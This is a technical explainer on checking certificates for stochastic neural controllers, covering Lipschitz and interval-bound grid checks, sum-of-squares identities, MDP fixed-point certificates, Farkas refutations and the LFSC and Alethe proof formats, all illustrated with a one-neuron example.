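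## How the conditions on a supermartingale are checked

The supplier of a function $V$ must show that the RASM conditions hold at every state they apply to. One line of algebra was enough for $V(x) = x/4$, but nobody can average the networks that Žikelić and colleagues train over random disturbances by hand. A program has to check the conditions, and it can examine only finitely many states.

### From one state to a whole cell

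The original method lays a grid over the state space and bounds how much the relevant functions can change between grid points. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $\delta$ changes its output by at most $L\delta$. Let $L_V$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ be Lipschitz constants for the certificate, the policy and the dynamics.

Suppose a program has computed the expected decrease at one state $\tilde x$, and let $x$ be any state within distance $\tau$ of it. The policy's actions at the two states differ by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so state and action together differ by at most $(1+L_\pi)\tau$. For any given disturbance, the next states differ by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, and the values of $V$ there by at most $L_V$ times as much. $V(x)$ itself can be lower than $V(\tilde x)$ by at most $L_V\tau$. So if

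$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),\omega))\big] < V(\tilde x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(1+L_\pi)+1\big),$$

then $V$ also falls on average at $x$. A single strict inequality covers the whole neighbourhood. Žikelić and colleagues test the corners of the grid cells. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, test the centre of each cell instead, and they replace the allowance $L_V\tau$ with a direct lower bound on $V$ over the cell, which is usually tighter.

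In the one-neuron example, $L_V = \frac14$, $L_\pi = \frac12$ and $L_f = 1$, so $K = \frac58$. The true decrease at $\tilde x$ is $(\tilde x - 1)/8$, and a cell passes if this exceeds $\frac58\tau$, which means $\tau < (\tilde x-1)/5$. This limit is lowest for the cell next to the target. With cells 0.4 wide, that cell has its centre at 2.2 and $\tau = 0.2$, which is below the limit of 0.24, so all fifteen cells covering the interval from 2 to 8 pass. With cells 0.5 wide, the first cell fails, even though $V$ is a valid certificate.

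The check fails because Lipschitz constants don't record the direction of a change. When $x$ rises by 1, the controller offsets $\frac12$ of the increase, so the next state rises by only $\frac12$. The formula for $K$ adds the sizes of the two effects and allows for a rise of $\frac32$. For neural networks the estimate is looser still, because computing the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is intractable and tools use an upper bound instead.

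High probabilities make this worse, because they require a steep $V$. Badings and colleagues give the smallest possible constant:

$$L_V \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{dist}(X_0, X_U)}\left(\frac{1}{1-p} - 1\right).$$

In the example, the two sets are 4 apart, and $V = x/4$ has the smallest Lipschitz constant possible for a certificate with $p=\frac12$, which is $\frac14$. For $p = 0.999999$, the smallest possible constant is about 250,000. A logarithmic certificate reduces it to about 3.5.

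### Averages over the noise

The left side of the test is an average over all disturbances, and for a neural $V$ there is generally no formula for it. The program therefore splits the disturbances into cells $C$ and assumes the worst inside each:

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),\omega))\big] \le \sum_C \mathbb{P}(\omega \in C)\,\sup_{\omega\in C} V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),\omega)).$$

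The check bounds the worst case with interval arithmetic, which takes a range of inputs to the network and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every output those inputs can produce.

The shock in the one-neuron example takes only two values, so it needs no such bound. If the noise were instead spread evenly over $[0,1]$, with the same average of 0.5, a program using a single noise cell would have to treat the noise as always 1, and the decrease at $x=2$ would shrink from $\frac18$ to zero. With $k$ equal cells, the decrease shrinks by only $\frac{1}{8k}$, so ten cells preserve nine tenths of it. But the program has to repeat this sum at every grid point, and $m$ independent disturbances need $k^m$ noise cells.

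The grid grows even faster. Badings and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all coordinates, so in $d$ dimensions a cell with radius $\tau$ has sides of length $2\tau/d$. With $\tau = 0.2$ and a state space 10 units long in every direction, this gives 25 cells in one dimension, 2,500 in two, about 420,000 in three and 100 million in four. After a failed round, they refine only the cells where a smaller cell could repair the failure, which excludes any cell where $V$ actually rises on average at the centre.

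### Interval bounds in continuous time

Neustroev and colleagues use no Lipschitz constant. Their decrease condition concerns $\mathcal{G}V$, the average rate of change of $V$. They build one network that computes $V$ and another that computes $\mathcal{G}V$, and bound the outputs of both over whole cells by interval bound propagation, the layer-by-layer method described above. If the upper bound on $\mathcal{G}V$ is negative, the decrease condition holds throughout the cell. Otherwise the program halves the cell in every dimension, which makes $2^l$ smaller cells in $l$ dimensions, and checks each of those in the same way, up to a fixed depth. The program often had to split cells in their experiments, because the bounds on $\mathcal{G}V$ are much looser than those on $V$.

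Interval bounds can also be too wide. In the one-neuron example, the controller's action on the cell $[2, 2.4]$ lies between −1.2 and −1, so adding the two intervals puts $x+u$ between 0.8 and 1.4. The true range is 1 to 1.2. The calculated range is wider because it pairs the largest state with the weakest action, which never occur together. The decrease condition still passes for this cell, but it fails once the cell is 0.5 wide, the same width at which the Lipschitz test failed. Intervals tend to do better in larger networks because they depend on how the network behaves inside the cell, while a Lipschitz constant must cover the network's steepest point anywhere.

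### Sum-of-squares polynomials

Polynomials permit a check without any grid, because a sum of squares is never negative. To show that $\gamma(x) \ge 0$ only where $h(x) \ge 0$, it is enough to find two sums of squares, $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$, with

$$\gamma(x) = \lambda_0(x) + \lambda_1(x)\,h(x).$$

In the one-neuron example, the expected decrease with $\varepsilon = \frac18$ requires $(x-2)/8 \ge 0$ on the interval $[2,10]$, which is the set where $(x-2)(10-x) \ge 0$. The following identity proves it:

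$$\frac{x-2}{8} = \left(\frac{x-2}{8}\right)^2 + \left(\frac18\right)^2 (x-2)(10-x).$$

A checker multiplies out the brackets and compares the coefficients of $1$, $x$ and $x^2$. It can do this with exact fractions, so there is no rounding error, and the result doesn't depend on how the squares were found. The squares are much closer to a certificate in the strict sense than a grid is.

Finding the squares is a numerical optimisation problem, so rounding matters. The solver may return 0.0156249 where the exact coefficient is $\frac{1}{64} = 0.015625$, and the two sides of the identity no longer match. Somebody has to convert the coefficients to fractions and move the remaining error into $\lambda_0$, which works only if $\lambda_0$ has enough slack to stay a sum of squares. Mazouz and colleagues acknowledge concerns about the numerical validity of these methods, and point to more stable solvers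 and separate work on certifying the results. They computed their own certificates with a numerical toolchain in Julia.

The other restriction is size. A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables has $\binom{n+d}{d}$ coefficients, so with three variables it has 84 at degree 6 and 2,925 at degree 24. Mazouz and colleagues estimate that the amount of computation grows with the cube of this number. If the certificate can change with the time remaining, a lower degree is enough. On a three-dimensional aircraft model, a fixed certificate of degree 24 proved a success probability of 90% in about seven minutes, while a time-varying one of degree 6 proved 98% in just over one minute. On a three-room heating model, a fixed certificate of degree 8 proved nothing after 88 minutes, while a time-varying one of degree 6 proved 79% in 100 minutes, close to the 82% seen in simulations.

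The identity above also works only because every state in the example is nonnegative, so the neuron is always active and the controller is the polynomial $-x/2$.

### What the tools leave in the trusted base

The algorithms of Žikelić and colleagues and of Neustroev and colleagues return only a verdict, and neither group describes a proof file. A sceptic can write a new verifier for the weights of $V$ and the policy, which avoids the training but repeats the entire check. $V$ therefore doesn't meet McConnell and colleagues' requirement that a witness be trivial to check. A sum-of-squares certificate comes closer, because its polynomials and their multipliers could be written to a file and checked by a short program once somebody has made them exact.

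In the neural methods, the trusted base includes the code that computes the bounds and the numerical library it uses. Neustroev and colleagues use auto_LiRPA. Žikelić and colleagues use JAX and also assume that the user supplies a correct Lipschitz constant for the dynamics.

Floating-point arithmetic is part of the trusted base too. A rigorous interval calculation rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, while neural network libraries normally round to the nearest number they can store. The rounding error grows with $V$. In single precision, the default in JAX, neighbouring numbers just below one million are $\frac{1}{16}$ apart. For $p = 0.999999$, an ordinary RASM reaches values of that size, where the program cannot reliably detect a decrease smaller than $\frac{1}{16}$.

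The verifier's logic needs checking too, because it is easy to get wrong, as the papers show. In their main text, Žikelić and colleagues correctly weight each noise cell by its probability, but the formula in their appendix uses the volume of the largest cell instead. The two agree when the cells are equal and the noise is uniform on an interval of length 1. If the noise is uniform on $[0, 0.1]$, however, the appendix formula gives only about a tenth of the true average, and a verifier that used it could accept a function that rises on average.

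The algorithm printed by Neustroev and colleagues has a similar problem at the edge of the region it checks. The decrease condition applies at every state where $V$ is at most some level $\beta$, but the algorithm tests only cells in which the upper bound on $V$ is at most $\beta$. It skips cells where only the lower bound is at most $\beta$, even though the condition may apply in part of each. Žikelić and colleagues avoid this gap by selecting cells by the lower bound. The programs used in the experiments may be correct in both cases, but a user who receives only the verifier's answer cannot check this.

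### A checked certificate for finite systems

This problem already has a good solution for systems with finitely many states. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) deals with Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which a controller picks an action at each state and the next state is then chosen at random. Tools called model checkers compute the probability of reaching a target in such a system. The paper lists four ways these tools can be wrong: ordinary bugs, unnoticed unsoundness in their algorithms, floating-point errors, and faults in third-party libraries.

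The certificate for an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target assigns a number $x(s)$ to every state $s$. This number must be 1 at target states. At every other state, it must be at least the average of $x$ over the possible next states, for every action. The Knaster–Tarski fixed-point theorem then implies that no strategy reaches the target from $s$ with probability above $x(s)$. The idea is the same as for a supermartingale, but there are only finitely many inequalities, so a program can check them one by one.

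For a lower bound, the inequality is reversed and is not enough by itself. A state that leads only to itself satisfies $x(s) \le x(s)$ for any value, so $x(s)=1$ would pass even though the system never reaches the target. The certificate therefore includes a rank for each state. Outside the target, a state's rank must be higher than that of at least one possible next state, and a state with an infinite rank must have $x(s) = 0$. In a RASM, the strictly positive $\varepsilon$ rules out the same problem.

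In the one-neuron example, the states fall into the same four groups as in the calculation of the true success probability. There is only one action to consider, and each step brings a shock with probability 0.1. Treating the unsafe group as final gives this certificate:

| Group of states | Lower bound | Upper bound | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Initial set | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
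| After one shock | 0.88 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | infinite |

For the lower bound at the initial set, the checker computes $0.9 + 0.1\times 0.88 = 0.988$, which is at least 0.98. For the lower bound after one shock, it computes $0.9 \times 0.98 = 0.882$, which is at least 0.88. The upper bounds also hold, since $0.9 + 0.1\times 0.90 = 0.99$ is at most 0.99 and $0.9\times 0.99 = 0.891$ is at most 0.90. So the success probability lies between 98% and 99%. The proof doesn't require computing the exact value, which is about 98.9%.

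Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that their certificates are sound, and generated a verified checker from that work. They then extended Storm, an established model checker, to produce the certificates and used them to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection. Storm still computes with floating-point numbers, but if an error makes a certificate invalid, the checker rejects it.

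This does not carry over directly to a neural controller with continuous states, because somebody must first replace the continuous system with a finite one, and the certificate does not cover that step. The four groups in the example are exact, but the replacement usually introduces an error at every time step. Žikelić and colleagues note that the finite model must then grow with the length of time it covers.

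### The one-neuron controller as a linear query

The decrease condition for $V(x) = x/4$ can also become a question for a solver, without a grid or a finite model. Let $r$ be the neuron's output and $e$ the average next state. The average shock is $\frac12$, so $e = x - r/2 + \frac12$. Because $V$ is linear, the average of $V$ at the next state is $e/4$. The condition with $\varepsilon = \frac18$ thus becomes $x - e \ge \frac12$ for every $x$ above 2. Its negation is that some $x$, $r$ and $e$ satisfy

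$$x > 2, \qquad r = \max(0,x), \qquad e = x - \tfrac{r}{2} + \tfrac12, \qquad x - e < \tfrac12.$$

In each of the neuron's two regimes, all of these constraints are linear.

Farkas' lemma describes what a proof of UNSAT looks like for linear constraints. A finite set of inequalities $a_i \cdot z \le b_i$ has no solution in real numbers exactly when there are multipliers $y_i \ge 0$ for which

$$\sum_i y_i a_i = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i y_i b_i < 0.$$

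Multiplying each inequality by its $y_i$ and adding the results then gives the contradiction "zero is at most a negative number". An equation may have a multiplier of either sign, because its sides are equal. If a strict inequality has a positive multiplier, the contradiction may also be $0 < 0$.

A checker uses only the easy half of the lemma, that the constraints have no solution if such multipliers exist. The harder half is that they exist whenever the constraints have no solution. If the constraints have only rational coefficients, the multipliers can be rational too, so the check can be exact.

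In the active case $r = x$, and the multipliers are 1, 2, 2 and −1:

| Constraint | With zero on the right | Multiplier | Left side after multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x > 2$ | $2 - x < 0$ | 1 | $2 - x$ |
| $x - e < \frac12$ | $x - e - \frac12 < 0$ | 2 | $2x - 2e - 1$ |
| $e = x - \frac r2 + \frac12$ | $e - x + \frac r2 - \frac12 = 0$ | 2 | $2e - 2x + r - 1$ |
| $r = x$ | $r - x = 0$ | −1 | $x - r$ |

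In the last column, all the variables and constants cancel, leaving $0 < 0$. In the inactive case, $x \le 0$, and adding this to $2 - x < 0$ gives $2 < 0$. The neuron has no other cases, so this proves the decrease condition for every state above 2.

The other conditions are even simpler to check. For example, the safety condition fails only if some $x \ge 8$ has $x/4 < 2$, and adding multiples of these two inequalities gives a contradiction. But the multipliers don't show that the constraints were derived correctly, so the average shock of $\frac12$, the step from $V$ to $e/4$ and the theorem that turns the conditions into a probability all remain in the trusted base.

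### Where the exact reduction stops

The variable $e$ works because, when $V$ is linear, the average of $V$ over the possible next states equals $V$ at the average next state. The two can differ for the better certificate $V_2(x) = \max(0, x-1.5)/2.5$. At $x=2$ the average next state is 1.5, where $V_2$ is 0, but the average of $V_2$ over the two possible next states is 0.18. A query that used $e$ would understate this average and could accept an invalid certificate.

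The correct query contains three copies of $V_2$, one for the current state and one for each value of the shock, evaluated at $x/2$ and $x/2+5$. Together with the controller, they have four neurons and up to 16 cases, but only two cases are possible when $x$ is above 2. Farkas multipliers can still refute each case, but they are not enough for the networks of Žikelić and colleagues. The last layer of those networks applies a smooth function to keep $V$ positive, so fixing the regime of each ReLU does not make the constraints linear.

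Continuous noise makes the query nonlinear even for $V_2$. If the noise is uniform on $[0,1]$, then for $x$ between 1 and 3 the expected value of $V_2$ at the next state is $(x-1)^2/20$, which is quadratic. To keep the query linear, one can split the noise range into cells, give each cell its own noise variable and copy of $V$, and weight each copy by its cell's probability. An UNSAT answer still proves the expected decrease, but a satisfying assignment may be a false alarm because the query lets the noise take its worst value in every cell at once.

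For a policy and a certificate with 256 hidden ReLU neurons each, linear dynamics and ten noise cells, this query contains eleven copies of $V$ and one of the policy, or 3,072 neurons in all. A solver can rule out many combinations of regimes together, but its refutation must still cover every combination and may contain a very large number of small Farkas arguments.

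## LFSC: proof rules written as types, with small programs attached

A refutation made up of thousands of Farkas arguments needs a file format and a program to check it. Designing one format for all SMT solvers is hard because the solvers support different theories and reason by different rules. In *SMT Proof Checking Using a Logical Framework*, Stump, Oe and colleagues (2012) consider a single set of rules impractical and instead propose a common language for writing rules, called LFSC (Logical Framework with Side Conditions). A solver's developers write their rules in a text file called the signature. One checker reads the signature and can then check any proof that uses those rules.

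### Proofs as terms, statements as types

LFSC extends the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), which Harper, Honsell and Plotkin published in 1993. LF checks proofs the way a compiler checks types in a program. If a function takes two whole numbers, the compiler rejects a program that passes it a piece of text. In LF, each statement has its own type, and the values of that type are the proofs of the statement. For example, a value of type $\text{holds}(a = b)$ is a proof that $a = b$.

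A proof rule is then a function that takes proofs and returns a proof. The rule that equality is transitive has the type

$$\Pi\, t_1, t_2, t_3 : \text{term}.\;\; \text{holds}(t_1 = t_2) \to \text{holds}(t_2 = t_3) \to \text{holds}(t_1 = t_3),$$

where $\Pi$ means "for all". Given a proof $p$ of $a = b$ and a proof $q$ of $b = c$, the rule returns a proof of $a = c$. If somebody supplies $q$ first and $p$ second, the types don't fit and the checker rejects the proof.

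A complete proof is a term, an expression that nests such functions inside one another. The checker computes the term's type and compares it with the claim. It has no built-in knowledge of equality, because the rule's type contains everything it needs.

Reasoning from an assumption also fits this scheme. A proof of B that assumes A is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. So a refutation of some constraints is a function that takes a supposed proof of each constraint and returns a proof of a contradiction.

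### Programs that the checker runs

In pure LF, every arithmetical step has to appear in the proof. Stump and colleagues give the example of adding $n$ terms and then subtracting the same terms in a different order. The result is obviously zero, but a proof that uses only the rules for regrouping and swapping terms needs at least on the order of $n \log n$ steps. Proofs from SMT solvers can already take up gigabytes.

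LFSC therefore allows a rule to have a side condition, a small program that the checker runs whenever a proof uses the rule. The following declaration adds two strict inequalities. It is a simplified version of a rule from Reynolds, Tinelli and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Proof Systems for Linear Real Arithmetic with LFSC*:

```
(declare lra_add_>>
  (! p1 poly (! p2 poly (! p3 poly
  (! u1 (positive p1)
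  (! u2 (positive p2) (^ (poly_add p1 p2) p3)
     (positive p3)))))))
```

`declare` introduces a new rule and its name, in which "lra" stands for linear real arithmetic. LFSC writes $\Pi$ as an exclamation mark, so the second line means "for all polynomials $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$". The type `positive p` contains the proofs that $p > 0$, and the rule requires two of these, `u1` and `u2`. The part that begins with `^` is the side condition. The checker runs the program `poly_add` on $p_1$ and $p_2$ and confirms that the result is $p_3$. The last line is the type of the rule's result, which is a proof that $p_3 > 0$.

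In a proof, the user can write an underscore in place of each polynomial, because the checker can infer it from the other arguments. The side-condition language has recursion, pattern matching, and whole numbers and fractions of any size, so the arithmetic is exact. If a side-condition program fails or returns the wrong value, the checker rejects the step.

Side conditions also simplify resolution, the rule that derives "b or c" from "a or b" and "not a or c". The program for this rule checks that the chosen variable occurs in the first clause and its negation in the second. It then deletes both, joins what remains and removes duplicates. Without side conditions, the proof is longer because it needs extra rules to move the variable to the front of each clause and to merge duplicates.

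Developers can choose how much work to leave to side conditions, from none at all to a whole decision procedure in a single rule. Stump and colleagues wrote a second version of resolution that postpones the tests on the variable and does them all in one pass. Checking became five times faster on average, but the program is longer and more complex, and an error in it could make the checker accept a false claim.

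One objection to LFSC is that a proof assistant with a fixed kernel would leave less to trust. Stump and colleagues reply that such a kernel also computes, but less visibly. They cite a method for checking resolution proofs in Isabelle that represents a clause as a set of assumptions, so that Isabelle's core does the sorting and merging. This is a fair point about where the computation happens, but Isabelle's core has had many users who might have noticed an error in it, while a side condition in a new signature may have had very few.

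### The one-neuron refutation as a term

In the active case of the one-neuron controller, the negated decrease condition gives four constraints. Reynolds and colleagues' rules work on polynomials compared with zero, so the constraints become

$$h_1: x - 2 > 0, \qquad h_2: e - x + \tfrac12 > 0, \qquad h_3: e - x + \tfrac r2 - \tfrac12 = 0, \qquad h_4: r - x = 0.$$

With the underscores left out and the rule names slightly simplified, the refutation is the following term:

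```
(lra_contra>
  (lra_add_=> h4
    (lra_add_=> (lra_mult_c= -2 h3)
      (lra_add_>> h1
        (lra_mult_c> 2 h2)))))
```

The multipliers are the Farkas coefficients found earlier, except that those on the equations have changed sign because the inequalities now point the other way. The checker works from the inside out, and the last addition derives $0 > 0$. The outermost rule, `lra_contra>`, takes a proof that $p > 0$ and returns a proof of a contradiction. Its side condition succeeds only if $p$ is a constant that is not positive.

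Each $h$ is short for a smaller term, because the solver's input contains the formula $x > 2$, not the polynomial $x - 2$. The term for $h_1$ uses five rule applications. Two convert $x$ and 2 to polynomials, and another subtracts the second polynomial from the first. The remaining two establish that $x > 2$ is equivalent to $x - 2 > 0$ and apply this equivalence to the assumption.

The inactive case, where $x \le 0$, needs only one addition and `lra_contra>`. To combine the cases, two further rules from Stump and colleagues turn each refutation into a clause. The active case becomes "at least one of the four constraints is false", and the inactive case becomes "$x > 2$ is false or $x \le 0$ is false". The neuron provides the clause "$r = x$ or $x \le 0$". Five resolution steps then reduce these clauses and the three remaining constraints to the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies,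 so the whole term certifies the answer UNSAT.

### The signature is part of what one trusts

A correct checker will still accept false claims if the signature contains a bad rule. For example, `lra_mult_c>` multiplies a strict inequality by a number $c$, and its side condition requires $c > 0$. If the side condition mistakenly required only $c \ge 0$, a proof could multiply $x - 2 > 0$ by zero, obtain $0 > 0$ and derive a contradiction from $x > 2$ alone. The checker would accept this proof because every step follows the declared rules.

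Stump and colleagues prove that any term that passes the LFSC checker also has the right type in LF after the side conditions are erased. Side conditions can therefore only make the checker reject more terms. This does not make the rules sound, because many of them depend on their side conditions. For example, without its side condition, the resolution rule would derive any clause from any two others.

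LFSC offers no way to prove that a side condition is correct, and it doesn't guarantee that the side condition will finish running. An endless loop stalls the checker but doesn't make it accept anything. To check correctness, users have to read the code. This is realistic for the arithmetic rules, whose side conditions take up about 60 lines and are about as complex as a program that sorts a list.

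In return, the same checker can handle a new logic once someone writes a signature for it. *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019) uses this approach for bit-vectors, the fixed-length binary numbers found in processors. The solver CVC4 gets part of each bit-vector proof from a SAT solver, which handles formulas over true/false variables and writes proofs in the DRAT format. One new signature has a side condition that checks the whole DRAT proof. A second is for LRAT, a version of DRAT with hints that speed up checking. A third is for extended resolution, and an external program first translates the DRAT proof into that system so that checking takes less computation. Users don't have to trust the translator, because the checker examines its output.

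### What checking costs

Stump and colleagues tested LFSC with two solvers. The first, clsat, handles constraints of the form $x - y \le c$ over whole numbers. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, it solved 542 of 622 problems without producing proofs. With proof production and checking, the number fell to 539. On those 539, the total time rose from 8.2 to 10.8 hours, an overhead of 31.6%. In one of the additional failures, the checker ran out of memory on a proof larger than 2 gigabytes. In some families of problems, checking took longer than solving. The worst case took 2.3 seconds to check and 0.2 seconds to solve.

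The second solver, CVC3, produced proofs in linear real arithmetic, the logic of the one-neuron query. Stump and colleagues included only problems for which CVC3 could produce a proof within 15 minutes, which were 201 of the 430 unsatisfiable problems in the benchmark collections. Solving these 201 took 3,083 seconds without proof production and 5,265 seconds with it. Checking the proofs took another 328 seconds, which is about nine times faster than solving without proof production.

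They also compared these proofs with proofs that imitate CVC3's own rules, which are mostly step-by-step. The arithmetic parts were 5.3 times smaller with the polynomial rules and took less than half as long to check. Total proof size fell only from 803 to 687 megabytes, because arithmetic made up only about 8% of the average proof. A refutation of a neural controller might benefit more if most of it consists of Farkas arguments.

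The checker is fast partly because it compiles side conditions to C++ instead of interpreting them, and because it checks a proof while reading it, without first storing the whole term. Reynolds and colleagues report that each technique makes checking about five times faster. Compiling the side conditions also adds a C++ compiler to the trusted base.

### Certificates for reactive controllers in Kind 2

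Many controllers are reactive programs, which repeat a cycle of reading inputs and computing outputs. Kind 2 is a model checker for such programs written in Lustre. It tries to prove invariants, which are properties that hold in every state the program can reach. In *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, Mebsout and Tinelli (2016) extended Kind 2 to produce LFSC proofs of its results. Their test problems included controllers from the railway and aerospace industries.

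To prove a property $P$, Kind 2 first produces a pair $(k, \varphi)$, where $k$ is a whole number and $\varphi$ is a property of states. The pair is valid if three things are true:

1. $\varphi$ holds in the first $k$ states of every run.
2. Whenever $\varphi$ holds in $k$ consecutive states, it holds in the next one.
3. $\varphi$ implies $P$.

The one-neuron controller has no useful invariant of this kind, because a run of shocks can drive it into the unsafe set. If an engineer can guarantee that two shocks never occur in a row, and wants to prove that $x$ stays below 8, the pair $(1, x < 8)$ still fails, because a shock at $x = 7.9$ leads to 8.95. The pair $(2, x < 8)$ works because the first two states are at most 4 and 7, and any two consecutive states below 8 are followed by a third below 8. If a shock comes next, there was none between the two states, so the later one is below 4 and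 the next is below 7. If no shock comes next, the next state is below 4.

Another valid pair has $k = 1$ and a more detailed $\varphi$: $x$ is below 8, and it is at most 4 unless the last step brought a shock. Kind 2 runs several proof methods at once, and they may find either sort of pair. The combined result often contains facts the proof does not need, so Kind 2 tries to lower $k$ and remove parts of $\varphi$ before going further. In 42% of the test problems, this shrank $\varphi$ by 74% on average. In one problem it removed 236 of 243 parts.

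CVC4 then checks the three conditions and produces a refutation of the negation of each. Mebsout and Tinelli wrote a signature with a rule for this form of induction, which takes the refutations for the first two conditions and returns a proof that $\varphi$ is an invariant. The rule's side conditions construct the formulas that CVC4 must have refuted from $k$, $\varphi$ and the program's description. Kind 2 therefore can't substitute an easier formula, for the same reason that a code producer can't in Necula's proof-carrying code. Another rule uses the third condition to conclude that $P$ is an invariant.

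The description of the program still comes from Kind 2, which could have translated the Lustre code wrongly. Mebsout and Tinelli therefore compare its translation with that of JKind, a similar tool that another team wrote in a different programming language. They build a combined system that gives both translations the same inputs, and prove that $P$ always has the same truth value in both. This proof gets its own certificate, which is evidence that the translation is right but would miss an error that both tools share.

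The LFSC checker accepted a proof of the invariant for about 80% of the problems that Kind 2 could solve in five minutes. The figure was about 60% with the comparison of translations included. The whole process took less than ten times as long as proving the property alone. Most failures came from gaps in CVC4's proof production.

Where CVC4 could not justify a step, it could use a rule called `trust_f`, which proves any formula. Mebsout and Tinelli acknowledge that this rule is unsound and may appear in their proofs, but they do not report how many proofs contain it. The 80% is therefore an upper limit on the share of problems with a complete proof.

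The intended users include developers of avionics software, who have to show regulators that their verification tools are reliable. With certificates, they could focus on the LFSC checker and its rules instead of the model checker. The *Proof Certificates* page in Kind 2's user documentation describes the same process, which still relies on the LFSC checker.

### From LFSC to Eunoia

CVC4's successor, cvc5, still supports LFSC, but not for all of its reasoning. According to cvc5's *Proof format* page on LFSC (as of February 2026), the signatures lack several of the solver's rules, and cvc5 writes a "trust" step wherever it uses one of them. A trust step asserts a formula without justification. The sample proof on that page ends with a trust step that asserts "false", the contradiction that the proof is supposed to establish. A checker that allows trust steps would accept that step alone as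 a refutation of anything. The file contains warnings about its trust steps, which a user should read before relying on a successful check.

The cvc5 team has since developed a new framework, first called AletheLF and now Eunoia, with a checker called Ethos. cvc5's *Proof format* page for the AletheLF version describes the framework as based on version 3 of SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. The team wanted a cleaner syntax, easier extension and a way to include proofs in other formats such as DRAT. Stump and colleagues had already listed a friendlier syntax for signatures as future work.

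In LFSC, cvc5 writes the formula "b or d" as "b or (d or false)", because the signature's "or" takes exactly two arguments and uses "false" to mark the end of a list. Anyone checking that a proof concerns the original problem has to recognize such encodings. This is easier when the proof language is close to the language of the problem.

Eunoia keeps the central idea of LFSC. A signature contains cvc5's proof rules, which its developers call the Cooperating Proof Calculus, and a general checker, Ethos, reads it. The signature is again part of what one has to trust. It is also incomplete. According to cvc5's *Proof format* page on the calculus, several rules have no Eunoia version yet, so switching to Eunoia does not by itself remove the holes.

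### Rules that nobody has supplied

The signatures that Mebsout and Tinelli use cover propositional logic, equality, linear arithmetic and induction over the steps of a program. They have no rules for expected values or differential equations, and cvc5 has no theory of either. The proof in the one-neuron example therefore does not cover the step from the random shock to the average next state $e$.

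An author could add some of what is missing. The shock has only two possible values, so a side condition could compute the average $0.9\,V(x/2) + 0.1\,V(x/2 + 5)$ with exact fractions. Continuous noise requires integrals, and a car moving in continuous time requires derivatives. The side-condition language has neither, so the author would have to represent them as symbols and write rules for manipulating them.

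The RASM theorem could also become a rule that takes proofs of the four conditions and returns a bound on the probability of success. Mebsout and Tinelli do much the same for induction. But a reader can verify the principle of induction over program steps in a few minutes, while the RASM theorem depends on a good deal of probability theory. LFSC would accept the theorem as an axiom, so somebody would have to prove it elsewhere.

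## Alethe: step-by-step proofs from SMT solvers

Alethe is a text format with a single list of rules, defined in a public document for every solver that uses it, whereas LFSC lets each solver's developers declare their own rules. The format began as the output of the SMT solver veriT, and its first version dates from a 2011 workshop. *Alethe* (2021) reviews this history and notes that other solvers now produce the format too. cvc5 is one of them.

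### Assumptions, steps and the empty clause

An SMT solver usually reads its problem from a file in the SMT-LIB language. The file is a list of commands, such as `declare-const` for an unknown and `assert` for a constraint. The one-neuron query, which looks for a state where the decrease condition fails, looks like this:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const r Real)
(declare-const e Real)
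(assert (> x 2.0))
(assert (< (- x e) 0.5))
(assert (= e (+ (- x (* 0.5 r)) 0.5)))
(assert (ite (> x 0.0) (= r x) (= r 0.0)))
(check-sat)
```

SMT-LIB puts the operator first, so `(> x 2.0)` means $x > 2$. The last constraint describes the neuron. It uses `ite`, short for "if-then-else", to set $r = x$ if $x > 0$ and $r = 0$ otherwise.

An Alethe proof is also a list of commands, with formulas written in the same way. It starts with `assume` commands, which repeat constraints from the problem file. The checker reads both files and rejects any assumption that does not match an `assert`. This prevents it from accepting a faulty solver's refutation of an easier problem as a refutation of this one.

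The rest of the proof consists mainly of `step` commands. Each has a name, a clause and a rule. Some rules also need premises, which are the names of earlier steps or assumptions, and some need further arguments. A clause is a list of formulas, at least one of which is true, so `(cl A B)` means "A or B". Every valid proof must derive the empty clause `(cl)`. Because this clause contains nothing that could be true, deriving it shows that the assumptions contradict each other.

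Proofs can also contain subproofs. The command `anchor` opens a subproof, which may start with temporary assumptions. If it assumes A and derives B, its closing step is the clause "not A, or B". Later steps can use this clause but nothing from inside the subproof. The checker can therefore delete the inner steps from memory once it has checked the whole subproof, which helps with proofs that are gigabytes in size.

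### Rules for a ReLU neuron

Resolution is the same rule as in LFSC, except that one step in Alethe can chain many resolutions together.

Two rules derive clauses from an if-then-else formula. Given "if A then B, otherwise C", `ite1` derives "A or C" and `ite2` derives "not A, or B". For the neuron, `ite1` gives the inactive case, "$x > 0$ or $r = 0$", and `ite2` gives the active case, "$x > 0$ is false or $r = x$".

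The rule `la_generic` handles linear arithmetic. It introduces a clause of linear inequalities, some of them negated, that is true whatever values the variables have. Negated equations may also appear. Its arguments are Farkas coefficients, one for each member of the clause. The Alethe specification describes how to check such a step, which amounts to the following:

1. Negate every member of the clause. The clause is always true if these negations can't all hold at once.
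2. Move the variables to the left and the constants to the right, and turn the inequalities round so that they all read $>$ or $\ge$.
3. Multiply each line by its coefficient. For an inequality, use the coefficient's absolute value, because a negative multiplier would reverse the inequality.
4. Add the lines. The variables must cancel and leave something impossible, such as $0 > 0$.

If the variables are whole numbers, the checker also tightens the inequalities before multiplying. For example, $4f > 0$ becomes $4f \ge 1$.

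### The complete proof

The following proof refutes the query:

```
(assume h1 (> x 2.0))
(assume h2 (< (- x e) 0.5))
(assume h3 (= e (+ (- x (* 0.5 r)) 0.5)))
(assume h4 (ite (> x 0.0) (= r x) (= r 0.0)))
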